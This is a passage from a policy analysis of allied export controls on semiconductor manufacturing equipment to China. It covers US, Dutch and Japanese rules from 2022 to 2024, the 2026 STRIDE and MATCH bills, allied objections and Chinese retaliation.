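| Wolf and Weinstein, 2022 | Techno-democracies in Europe and the Pacific | Strategic technology, supply chains, human rights | None specified | National law, with coordinated enforcement |
| Shivakumar and colleagues, 2022 | A coalition broader than Wassenaar | China's advanced chip sector | None specified | Joint customs work and checks on end users |
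| Bhandari, 2024 | Allies and some non-producers, with chip firms as observers | High-technology exports | Consultation | None specified |
| Brunel, 2024 | United States, Germany, Japan, Netherlands, South Korea, Taiwan | Advanced chip technology for China, Russia, Iran and North Korea | Each member can veto another's exports | Binding treaty |

Brunel's treaty would be stricter than COCOM, in which each member had a veto but the others had no legal duty to respect it. It would also be the hardest to create, because it would need a two-thirds vote in the U.S. Senate and none of the other five governments has formal diplomatic relations with Taiwan.

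Bhandari wanted to include countries that make no chipmaking equipment because Chinese firms might buy through subsidiaries there. He pointed to Singapore, where sales by some leading American chip firms rose fivefold in a year. He also acknowledged that consultation among members gives buyers time to stockpile. Admitting chip firms as observers would probably make this worse, since they would learn of new controls early and have an incentive to ship before the rules took effect.

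Reinsch preferred a series of "mini-regimes", each covering one technology and including only the few countries that make it. A small group of producers should reach agreement more easily than 42 governments. Just Security's *It Takes More Than Two to Tango* made a similar case in 2026, proposing a "CoCom 2.0" that would begin with chipmaking equipment and have the same six members as Brunel's treaty.

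Few of these writers used the Nuclear Suppliers Group as their model. The fullest comparison is in *Rethinking Multilateral Controls for a Competitive World* by Ford (2022), formerly the State Department's senior nonproliferation official. He argues that a common interest keeps the nuclear group working among rivals, and that no such interest exists for advanced conventional technology. He therefore recommends a COCOM-like group for chips, consisting of the United States, Japan, South Korea, the Netherlands, Taiwan and Britain, though he doubts that it could fully repeat COCOM's success against a country as technologically capable as China.

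*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, borrows more from nuclear policy. It compares advanced AI chips to fissile material and says governments should know where the chips are and keep them from terrorists and rogue states. China, the main target of most of the other proposals, could share that aim. But the paper's practical measures concern licensing and tracking chips, and it does not set out a suppliers' group with rules for members.

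### Whether the allies shared the American aim

Vaughan and Feng (2022), in *Washington's Multilateral Export Control Impasse*, doubted that the group Wolf and Weinstein proposed could work. They argued that China is far more integrated into world trade than the Soviet Union was, and that many American allies see it as less of a direct threat. Cutting off Chinese customers would also deprive chip firms of revenue that pays for research. They predicted that a new group would have narrower support than COCOM and weaker restrictions.

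Their doubts had some precedent. When China began a national chip project in the 1990s, Japanese, Dutch and German firms sold it sensitive equipment before American officials had finished discussing whether to license sales by American firms.

American officials described their aim more broadly than the allies did. Gina Raimondo, then commerce secretary, said of China in December 2023, "No way are we going to let them catch up." The Dutch government presented its controls as a way to prevent uncontrolled exports and reduce security risks, according to Bird & Bird's *Dutch national additional export control measures for advanced semiconductor manufacturing equipment* (2023). A government that accepted the Dutch aim but not the American one would license sales case by case where Washington would refuse them all.

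### Washington moves first

The Netherlands had already imposed the most important control in 2019, when it stopped granting licences for EUV sales to China under pressure from the Trump administration. This required no new law, because EUV machines were on the Wassenaar list and each member decides which licences to grant.

The list did not cover the best DUV machines, which are immersion machines that print through a thin layer of water. It covered lithography machines that used light with a wavelength below 193 nanometres, or that could print features of 45 nanometres or less by a set formula. Immersion machines use light of exactly 193 nanometres. The formula multiplies the wavelength by 0.35 and divides the result by the numerical aperture, a measure of the range of angles from which the lens collects light. For the best immersion machines, which have an aperture of 1.35, this gives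 about 50 nanometres. The formula does not account for the finer features that repeated exposures make possible.

On 7 October 2022 the United States adopted its own controls, which banned sales of high-end AI chips to any buyer in China and restricted equipment for making advanced chips there. Chips counted as advanced if they were logic chips of 16 nanometres or less, short-term memory (DRAM) of 18 nanometres or less, or storage memory (NAND) with at least 128 layers. The nanometre figures are names for generations of chips, and smaller numbers mean more advanced ones.

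Gregory Allen and Emily Benson describe two parts of the equipment rules in CSIS's *Clues to the U.S.-Dutch-Japanese Semiconductor Export Controls Deal* (2023). The United States listed 11 types of tool that are useful only for making advanced chips, and would by default refuse licences to sell them to Chinese-owned companies. For more general equipment, the restrictions depended on how advanced the factory's technology was. The Chinese chipmaker SMIC could buy such equipment for its 28-nanometre plants but not for its 14-nanometre ones. The rules were less strict for foreign-owned plants in China, and Washington soon gave Taiwanese and South Korean companies one-year authorisations to keep buying equipment.

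The rules also required Americans to get a licence before helping China produce advanced chips, even if the work involved only foreign goods. An American engineer employed by a foreign equipment maker could therefore need a licence to service a machine in China.

The United States had consulted its allies but acted without them. It wanted to move before Chinese firms could buy more, and to show that it would bear costs before asking others to. The costs were immediate, and Applied Materials, an American equipment maker, cut its sales forecast for the quarter by about $400 million.

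The danger was backfilling, in which Dutch and Japanese firms would supply substitutes for the American equipment China could no longer buy. Allen and Benson estimated that China would probably need decades to replace that equipment on its own, but perhaps only a year or two with Dutch or Japanese help. Dutch and Japanese firms had previously seen little profit in developing rivals to the leading American tools. With American firms shut out of China, the investment might have become worthwhile, and the resulting tools could then have competed with American ones everywhere.

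### An unpublished understanding

In late January 2023 the United States reached a deal with Japan and the Netherlands. The three governments did not publish it, and some officials told CSIS that it was an "understanding" with details still to settle. Sources familiar with it said that Japan and the Netherlands had agreed to restrict exports of advanced lithography equipment and to stop their firms from replacing equipment that American firms could no longer sell. China had a record of using trade to punish governments that displeased it, so secrecy probably made it easier to agree, as it had in COCOM.

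Japan and the Netherlands turned the understanding into separate national rules, and neither needed a new statute to do so. Japan put licence requirements on 23 types of chipmaking equipment in July 2023, using a foreign trade law first passed in 1949. The Dutch rules took effect on 1 September 2023 and covered ASML's NXT:2000 series and more advanced DUV immersion machines.

The Netherlands based its controls on Article 9 of an EU regulation, which lets a member state control unlisted goods for reasons of public security, as Allen and Isaac Goldston report in CSIS's *Understanding U.S. Allies' Current Legal Authority to Implement AI and Semiconductor Export Controls* (2025). It could therefore act without a vote of the other EU governments. Allen and Benson had expected the Dutch to invoke Article 4, which covers goods that may contribute to weapons of mass destruction. They thought American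 officials had stressed the link between chips and Chinese nuclear weapons partly to make that easier.

The United States continued to act unilaterally after the understanding. In October 2023 it began restricting two older ASML immersion machines, the 1970i and 1980i, on the grounds that they contained some American parts. Members of the Dutch parliament asked what this meant for the country's sovereignty, and ASML had to deal with two licensing systems. The Netherlands added the machines to its own rules on 7 September 2024. Reuters, in *Dutch government retakes export control over two ASML tools from US*, described this as a practical step that should ease tension. The trade minister, Reinette Klever, said that technological developments had increased the security risks of exporting the machines.

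### What China bought during the delay

Japan and the Netherlands announced their planned controls in March 2023, which gave Chinese firms four to six months' notice. China imported $5 billion worth of chipmaking equipment in June and July 2023, up 72 per cent from $2.9 billion in the same months of 2022, according to a *Financial Times* analysis of Chinese customs data that Allen and Goldston cite. Most of the imports came from the Netherlands and Japan.

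These figures cover all chipmaking equipment, so they do not show how many DUV machines China bought. Some of the increase might have happened without the controls, because heavily subsidised Chinese firms were expanding production of older chips. But the timing fits a rush to buy, and Allen and Goldston call the purchases a massive stockpiling effort.

Chinese firms also stocked up on the older immersion machines that the first Dutch rules left out. The American restriction on these machines began in October 2023, so Just Security probably overstates the gap in describing them as in effect unlicensed until September 2024. Still, SMIC and others had enough machines to make advanced chips through repeated exposures. ASML's chief executive, Christophe Fouquet, said in September 2024 that Chinese firms would be able to reach 7, 5 and eventually 3 nanometres this way, but would spoil too many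 chips for it to make economic sense. A state that wants the chips for security reasons may accept that loss.

### What allied law could not reach

Wolf told the Senate in February 2023 that the allied controls would leave Dutch and Japanese companies free to sell China goods and services that their American competitors could not. Allen and Goldston's later survey found that the legal differences were large.

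| Type of control | United States | Allies |
|---|---|---|
| Lists of goods | Can go beyond the regimes' lists and single out China | Can generally go beyond the lists, but chip controls are not China-wide, with a partial exception for Taiwan |
| Named buyers | Entity List, which includes Chinese chip and AI firms | The EU must use sanctions; Japan, South Korea and Taiwan have narrower powers |
| Uses of goods | Covers advanced chip production in China | Mostly limited to military uses and weapons of mass destruction |
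| Help from citizens and firms | Covers support for advanced chip production in China | Export control law covers only weapons of mass destruction |
| Goods made abroad | Foreign direct product rule | No meaningful equivalent |

A firm can easily avoid an export control if it can make the goods in another country. In 2019 Japan began requiring individual licences to export certain chipmaking chemicals to South Korea. Japanese firms responded by making the chemicals at subsidiaries in South Korea, which was legal but defeated the purpose of the controls.

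Allen and Goldston do not think legal gaps fully explain the allies' caution. Japan and the Netherlands imposed important controls under existing law, so they could perhaps have done so sooner. Political will and the capacity to enforce the rules also mattered. For example, Japan reportedly did not adopt a presumption of denial, although governments can generally decide how strictly to review licences. Vaughan and Feng were therefore too pessimistic about whether the main producers would join, but largely right that they would accept milder restrictions.

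### The foreign direct product rule

The United States filled some of the gaps by applying its own law abroad. Its foreign direct product rule can require an American licence for a sale between two foreign companies, even if the goods never enter the United States.

Suppose a Chinese AI company designs a powerful chip and hires a Taiwanese factory to make it. Under the foreign direct product rule, the chip counts as a direct product if the factory used specified kinds of American technology or software, or equipment derived from them. Whether the factory then needs an American licence depends on the chip's destination and use. If the chip is headed to China and is powerful enough to fall under the AI chip controls, the factory must apply for a licence, which the US government will normally refuse. A factory that ships anyway risks American penalties and losing access to American tools. Taiwan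 publicly agreed to support enforcement of the October 2022 version of the rule.

In September 2024 the United States introduced worldwide licence requirements for certain quantum computers, chipmaking equipment and other advanced technologies that the multilateral regimes did not yet control. A new licence exception, Implemented Export Controls, exempted exports to countries that had equivalent controls on the same items. The Bureau of Industry and Security, which runs export controls at the Commerce Department, announced the change in *Department of Commerce Implements Controls on Quantum Computing and Other Advanced Technologies* (2024) on 5 September, a day before the Dutch announced their extension. The bureau added Denmark, Finland and Japan to its table of eligible countries for some items on 17 September, according to its *Updated License Exception Implemented Export Controls (IEC)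 Eligible Items and Destinations* (2024).

This came close to the reward that Wolf and Weinstein had proposed, but there was no club with a charter or common decision-making body. The US government alone decided which countries' controls were good enough.

In December 2024 the United States extended the foreign direct product rule to foreign-made chipmaking equipment containing any American-origin chip. A chip made with American machines counted as American, so the rule could cover almost any modern tool. Japan and the Netherlands were exempt because they had their own controls, but South Korean firms now needed American permission to sell China certain equipment and high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory used in AI chips. They could gain an exemption if their government adopted equivalent controls.

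## From agreement to pressure: US allies and chip controls, 2025–2026

By 2026 many members of Congress wanted to set a deadline for Japanese and Dutch controls to match American ones, and to end the December 2024 exemption for any country that missed it. In late April the House Foreign Affairs Committee advanced two bills on allied controls as part of a package of more than 20 export control bills.

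### The STRIDE and MATCH bills

The Semiconductor Technology Resilience, Integrity, and Defense Enhancement (STRIDE) Act would direct the Secretary of State to negotiate common controls with allies. According to FDD Action (2026), an advocacy group that supports the bill, it would cover equipment, design tools, intellectual property transfers and technical assistance. It would also cover chemicals such as photoresists, the light-sensitive coatings used in lithography. Just Security considers these a significant gap in current American rules.

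STRIDE relies mainly on diplomacy, but it includes a threat against countries that do not cooperate. Under the text introduced in the U.S. Congress, the State Department would send an interagency board recommendations for foreign direct product restrictions on chip technology from those countries.

The second bill, the *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware Act* (2026), or MATCH Act, is much more forceful. Representative Michael Baumgartner introduced it in the U.S. Congress on 2 April and then offered the committee a milder version, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 8170* (2026).

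Under the milder version, the Commerce and State departments would have 90 days to list "chokepoint" equipment, meaning tools and parts that no country of concern makes in high volume to the market leader's standard. The countries of concern are China, Iran, North Korea and Russia, and the State Department could add others. The departments would also list Chinese plants that make advanced chips and Chinese toolmakers' factories.

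Meanwhile, American diplomats would ask each supplier country to refuse nearly all sales of chokepoint equipment to China and to require licences for servicing machines in the listed plants. These rules would exempt existing foreign-owned plants in China.

After 240 days, the departments would have to certify that every supplier country had complied, or name those that had not. The Commerce Department would then have to impose American controls on equipment from the named countries. It could claim jurisdiction over the equipment, since the bill covers foreign-made items with any controlled American content. It could also cut off the American parts the equipment needs. If a country later adopted matching controls, Washington could lift its own. The law would expire after five years.

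News reports give different deadlines because the bill has changed. In June, Baumgartner proposed adding a third version, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026), to the annual defence bill.

| Provision | As introduced, April | Committee substitute, April | Defence bill amendment, June |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time for allies to align | 150 days | 240 days | 240 days |
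| One-time extension | Up to 90 days | Up to 60 days | Up to 60 days |
| Allied licences for sales to listed plants | Policy of denial | Presumption of denial | Presumption of denial |
| Servicing machines in those plants | Licence required, policy of denial | Licence required | Licence required |
| Allied part in drawing up the lists | None specified | None specified | Consultation |

An applicant has almost no chance under a policy of denial but can argue for an exception under a presumption of denial. The June version would also let the departments keep their certifications to Congress confidential. Confidentiality might help an ally that wanted to cooperate without provoking China, as secrecy did in 2023.

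The 2023 controls suggest how much the length of the deadline matters. Japan took more than five months to bring its rules into force after the January understanding, and the Netherlands took about seven. Both would have missed a 150-day deadline and met a 240-day one. But a longer deadline also gives Chinese firms more time to stockpile, as they did that summer. In all three versions, the rules for granting an extension reflect this risk.

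MATCH carries a weaker threat than the Battle Act did, but a more credible one. No president ever imposed the Battle Act's penalty. Under MATCH, the Commerce Department would have to act after at most one short extension. The committee and June versions also forbid any use of the extension that would harm American companies' technological lead over allied companies. Some allies suspected COCOM of serving American commercial interests, and this provision could raise the same suspicion about MATCH.

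### The 2027 defence bill

Congress has passed a defence authorisation act every year for more than half a century, so lawmakers often try to attach other bills to it. In July 2026 they moved to add MATCH and two bills on AI chips to the act. Beijing called the measures a threat to global supply chains (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*).

Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, first backed the chip measures on 3 December, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). Faisal (2026) described him in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* as the last lawmaker whose approval was needed.

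Ruben Gallego, a Democratic senator, said that MATCH was too broad and might be left out of the defence bill, in which case Congress could take it up in 2027. He still expected enough support for further restrictions on China, and a recent controversy over possible smuggling of Nvidia chips had increased that support. IO+'s *U.S. law affecting ASML may be postponed until 2027* (2026) reported his comments on 8 December, when Congress had not yet decided whether to include MATCH in the defence bill.

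Faisal reports that the version under negotiation gives allies 150 days and requires American permission for servicing. If so, negotiators have restored the original deadline but kept the milder servicing rule.

### The case for a sector-based CoCom 2.0

Just Security argues that the two bills could together produce the "CoCom 2.0" it proposes for chipmaking equipment. STRIDE would start the negotiations, trade agreements would reward countries that joined, and MATCH would penalise those that did not. Firms in member countries would then face the same rules and compliance costs. Chipmakers in Taiwan, South Korea and Japan would no longer have to compete with Chinese firms for ASML's DUV machines.

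Its example of a reward is the US-Taiwan trade agreement, which offers Taiwan better access to the American market. In return, Article 5.2 requires Taiwan to write the foreign direct product rule into its own export controls. This requirement goes further than Taiwan's earlier promise to support American enforcement.

Washington would find it difficult to offer the Netherlands the same bargain. The European Union negotiates trade agreements for its members, so Washington would have to make concessions to all 27 to change Dutch policy. Japan negotiates for itself, so it is a more plausible candidate.

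MATCH would also differ from COCOM, whose members decided together what to control and each had a veto. Under MATCH, American agencies would draw up the lists and judge whether allied rules were good enough. The consultation added in June would let allies give their views but not vote. MATCH alone would therefore be closer to the American licence exceptions of 2024, with an added penalty, than to a supplier club.

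The Netherlands did join a looser American-led group, Pax Silica, in June 2026. Its members declare that they will cooperate to secure the supply chains behind AI, from minerals to computing. But the declaration is not a treaty, has no control list and does not oblige members to refuse any sale. Joining did not commit the Netherlands to the terms of MATCH, which its government continued to oppose.

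### Why the Netherlands and Japan resist

The Dutch government's main objection is that it should decide what Dutch companies export. Prime Minister Jetten and the trade minister, Sjoerdsma, promised to do "everything in their power" to stop MATCH, and in December Sjoerdsma planned two days of talks in Washington. The European trade commissioner, Maroš Šefčovič, said allies should agree on export restrictions through consultation. Dutch members of parliament backed their government, and some wanted European measures to protect ASML, according to *美拟收紧对华芯片设备出口 荷兰国会力挺ASML* (2026), a Digitimes report carried by the Chinese portal 凤凰网.

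ASML earned 27 per cent of its revenue in China in 2025, according to CSIS's *New Momentum, Old Problems*, by Emily Benson and Lexi Linafelter. The company expected about 20 per cent in 2026. IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026) estimated that up to $9 billion in sales was at risk. The actual loss could be smaller, because the later versions of the bill allow licences for servicing and ASML could sell some of the machines to other customers.

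Lithography machines need spare parts, repairs and software updates for as long as they run. A ban on servicing would therefore gradually make the machines China stockpiled in 2023 and 2024 less useful, which a ban on new sales does not do. MATCH defines servicing broadly enough to include remote diagnosis, training and advice on adjusting a process.

Japan has similar reasons for caution. Canon and Nikon make lithography machines, and Tokyo Electron makes other chipmaking equipment that Chinese firms buy. CSIS reports that Japan, like the Netherlands, has restricted sales discreetly to limit Chinese retaliation and prefers to work through multilateral bodies. It adds that President Trump's comments about Japan, and his threats against a NATO ally, have made it harder for either government to justify closer cooperation to a domestic audience.

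Both governments controlled goods outside the Wassenaar list in 2023 under existing laws, so CSIS's further claim that neither can do so is too strong. Its broader point about legal limits has some merit, because MATCH asks for controls on particular Chinese plants and on servicing, where allied powers are weak. The bill would accept other measures with the same practical effect, such as refusing every licence for listed goods, but an ally might struggle to cover unlisted parts and technical advice by refusing licences.

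The United States may also lack the people to negotiate. According to CSIS, the Bureau of Industry and Security has lost many experienced staff, including some who negotiated earlier agreements, and has cut back its contacts with foreign governments. If so, a deadline of 150 or 240 days would put pressure on Washington as well as its allies.

### Would a ban speed up Chinese toolmaking?

ASML argues that a blockade would backfire by pushing China to develop its own equipment faster. The company has an obvious interest in this conclusion, but its reasoning is sound, if incomplete. A Chinese chipmaker that can buy ASML's machines has little reason to risk its production on a worse domestic one. If it cannot buy them, it becomes a customer for Chinese toolmakers, which badly need the revenue and the experience of running their machines in a real factory.

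CSIS goes further, arguing that the United States should sell China more technology because dependence gives Washington leverage. But that leverage is of little use unless Washington is willing to withhold the technology at some point.

Supporters of MATCH want to restrict Chinese toolmakers as well as chipmakers. The bill would deny the toolmakers American and allied parts, and it lists light sources, optics, lasers and power generators as possible chokepoints. To build a lithography machine, Chinese toolmakers would then need domestic versions of many components that are difficult to make. This should slow them at first, but it would also create a market for Chinese component makers.

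China was pursuing self-sufficiency before the bill appeared. In December 2025 it introduced a rule requiring chip plants to buy at least half of their equipment from domestic suppliers. CSIS treats this as a sign that further restrictions would speed up the effort. But China introduced the rule while it still had access to Dutch machines, so that access had not persuaded Beijing to rely on them. Foreign restrictions also cannot be the only cause of the effort, because China had a national chip project in the 1990s, long before the current controls.

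The effort has made little progress in lithography. CSIS estimates that domestic production meets only about 1 per cent of China's needs. Samsung and SK Hynix, which have plants in China, received one-year waivers from the domestic purchase rule to import DUV machines. Kemp's finding that many states could build a basic centrifuge on their own probably does not apply to lithography, where Chinese firms need to match a machine that only a few companies can make.

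The 1 per cent figure partly reflects Chinese firms' ability to buy better machines from ASML, so it is not a measure of how quickly they could improve if they had to. A tighter ban would probably reduce China's output of advanced chips for some years but also increase the chance that it eventually makes its own machines. How to weigh these effects depends largely on how important the next few years of AI development are.

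### What allied sales explain

If Chinese factories make almost none of the lithography machines China needs, then most of its ability to print chips depends on foreign machines, and gaps in allied controls matter a great deal. The clearest example is the older immersion machines that Chinese firms stockpiled before the Netherlands extended its rules.

Once the machines arrived, making advanced chips with them depended on Chinese effort. Engineers had to align repeated exposures accurately, and the state had to tolerate high costs and spoiled chips. Earlier Dutch controls would have left China with fewer machines, but would not have removed those already in its factories or the skills of the people running them.

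The same distinction applies to memory. China's two main producers are CXMT, which makes DRAM, and YMTC, which makes NAND. Both rely heavily on ASML equipment, according to CSIS, so abruptly ending sales and servicing would reduce their output. This would serve the purpose of the controls but could also raise memory prices worldwide. Prices already rose about 90 per cent in the first quarter of 2026 because of demand from AI data centres.

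China's progress in older chips is weaker evidence that the controls have failed. Just Security expects China to overtake Taiwan in 2027 as the largest producer of the "foundational" chips used in cars and appliances. The controls of 2022 to 2024 mostly did not cover the equipment used to make these chips, so even perfect allied enforcement would have allowed much of this growth.

ASML's sales are not good evidence of backfilling either. No American company makes comparable lithography machines, so ASML is not taking over orders that an American rival had to give up. Backfilling is more likely in etching and deposition, where Tokyo Electron competes directly with American firms. Showing this would require finding Chinese plants that switched to a Japanese tool after losing access to an American one. High Japanese sales to China would not be enough, because Chinese demand for older equipment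 was also growing.

The fall in China's share of ASML's sales from 27 to about 20 per cent is ambiguous for similar reasons. Tighter controls may have contributed, but so may the end of stockpiling or faster growth in sales to chipmakers elsewhere.

### American chip sales to China

While Congress pressed allies to sell less equipment, the Trump administration relaxed the October 2022 ban on selling high-end AI chips to China. By December 2026 Washington was considering licences case by case for Nvidia's H200, a powerful AI chip, but not for Blackwell, the next generation. Nvidia had stopped selling H200s under licence, but it still earned $2.4 billion in China in the previous quarter from less advanced chips, according to Faisal.

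Washington has tightened the rules elsewhere. The Bureau of Industry and Security said in June that exporters need a licence to sell advanced chips to Chinese companies' subsidiaries in third countries such as Malaysia. Two senators then asked the bureau to stop TSMC and other manufacturers from making advanced AI chips for such subsidiaries, as the Taipei Times reported in *Senators urge US government to close chip loophole* (2026).

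The two bills moving through Congress alongside the MATCH Act would tighten chip controls further. The AI Overwatch Act would ban sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months and give Congress 30 days to block licences for other advanced chips, but it would not ban the H200 outright. The Chip Security Act would require exporters to track the location or inventory of advanced AI chips sent abroad. Neither bill had become law by early December.

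There is a case for controlling equipment more strictly than chips, because a lithography machine can help to make chips for many years. Washington can also stop chip sales later. But this policy may allow an American company to sell to China while Dutch and Japanese companies give up sales. Other COCOM members had a similar complaint when the United States requested the most exceptions.

CSIS points out that the bills conflict with the administration's wish for a truce with China and its strategy of exporting American AI technology. An ally that accepted stricter controls to satisfy Congress could see the president relax American ones. Senate Democrats pressed Trump on the issue when he met Xi Jinping in September, as Roll Call reported in *AI export controls debate rages as Trump, Xi meet* (2026).

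### Chinese retaliation

China can also harm US allies economically if they cooperate with the controls. It has restricted exports of critical minerals, and the Netherlands depends on imports from China for some of its advanced manufacturing. In April 2026 Beijing issued two sets of regulations that strengthened its position, one of which combined its export controls and anti-sanctions powers in a single framework for protecting supply chains.

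The other regulation lets the Chinese government forbid foreign companies in China from obeying foreign laws it considers unjustified. If MATCH extended American rules to ASML's machines, the United States could penalize the company for servicing a Chinese customer, and China could penalize it for refusing. Just Security argues that allies can avoid this by adopting the controls themselves. ASML would then be obeying Dutch law, and China would lose its grounds for using the regulations.

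This would help with the legal conflict but would not prevent other forms of retaliation. In autumn 2025, partly because of American pressure, the Dutch government took control of Nexperia, a Chinese-owned maker of ordinary chips in the Netherlands. China retaliated against the company even though the decision was Dutch. The resulting shortages shut down Honda plants in Mexico, according to CSIS.

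An ally that joins the controls therefore risks losing Chinese supplies as well as Chinese customers. MATCH would have American agencies report on what further incentives allies might need, but it provides no money or trade concessions to compensate them. The United States asked for the COCOM embargo while giving Western Europe billions of dollars in aid.
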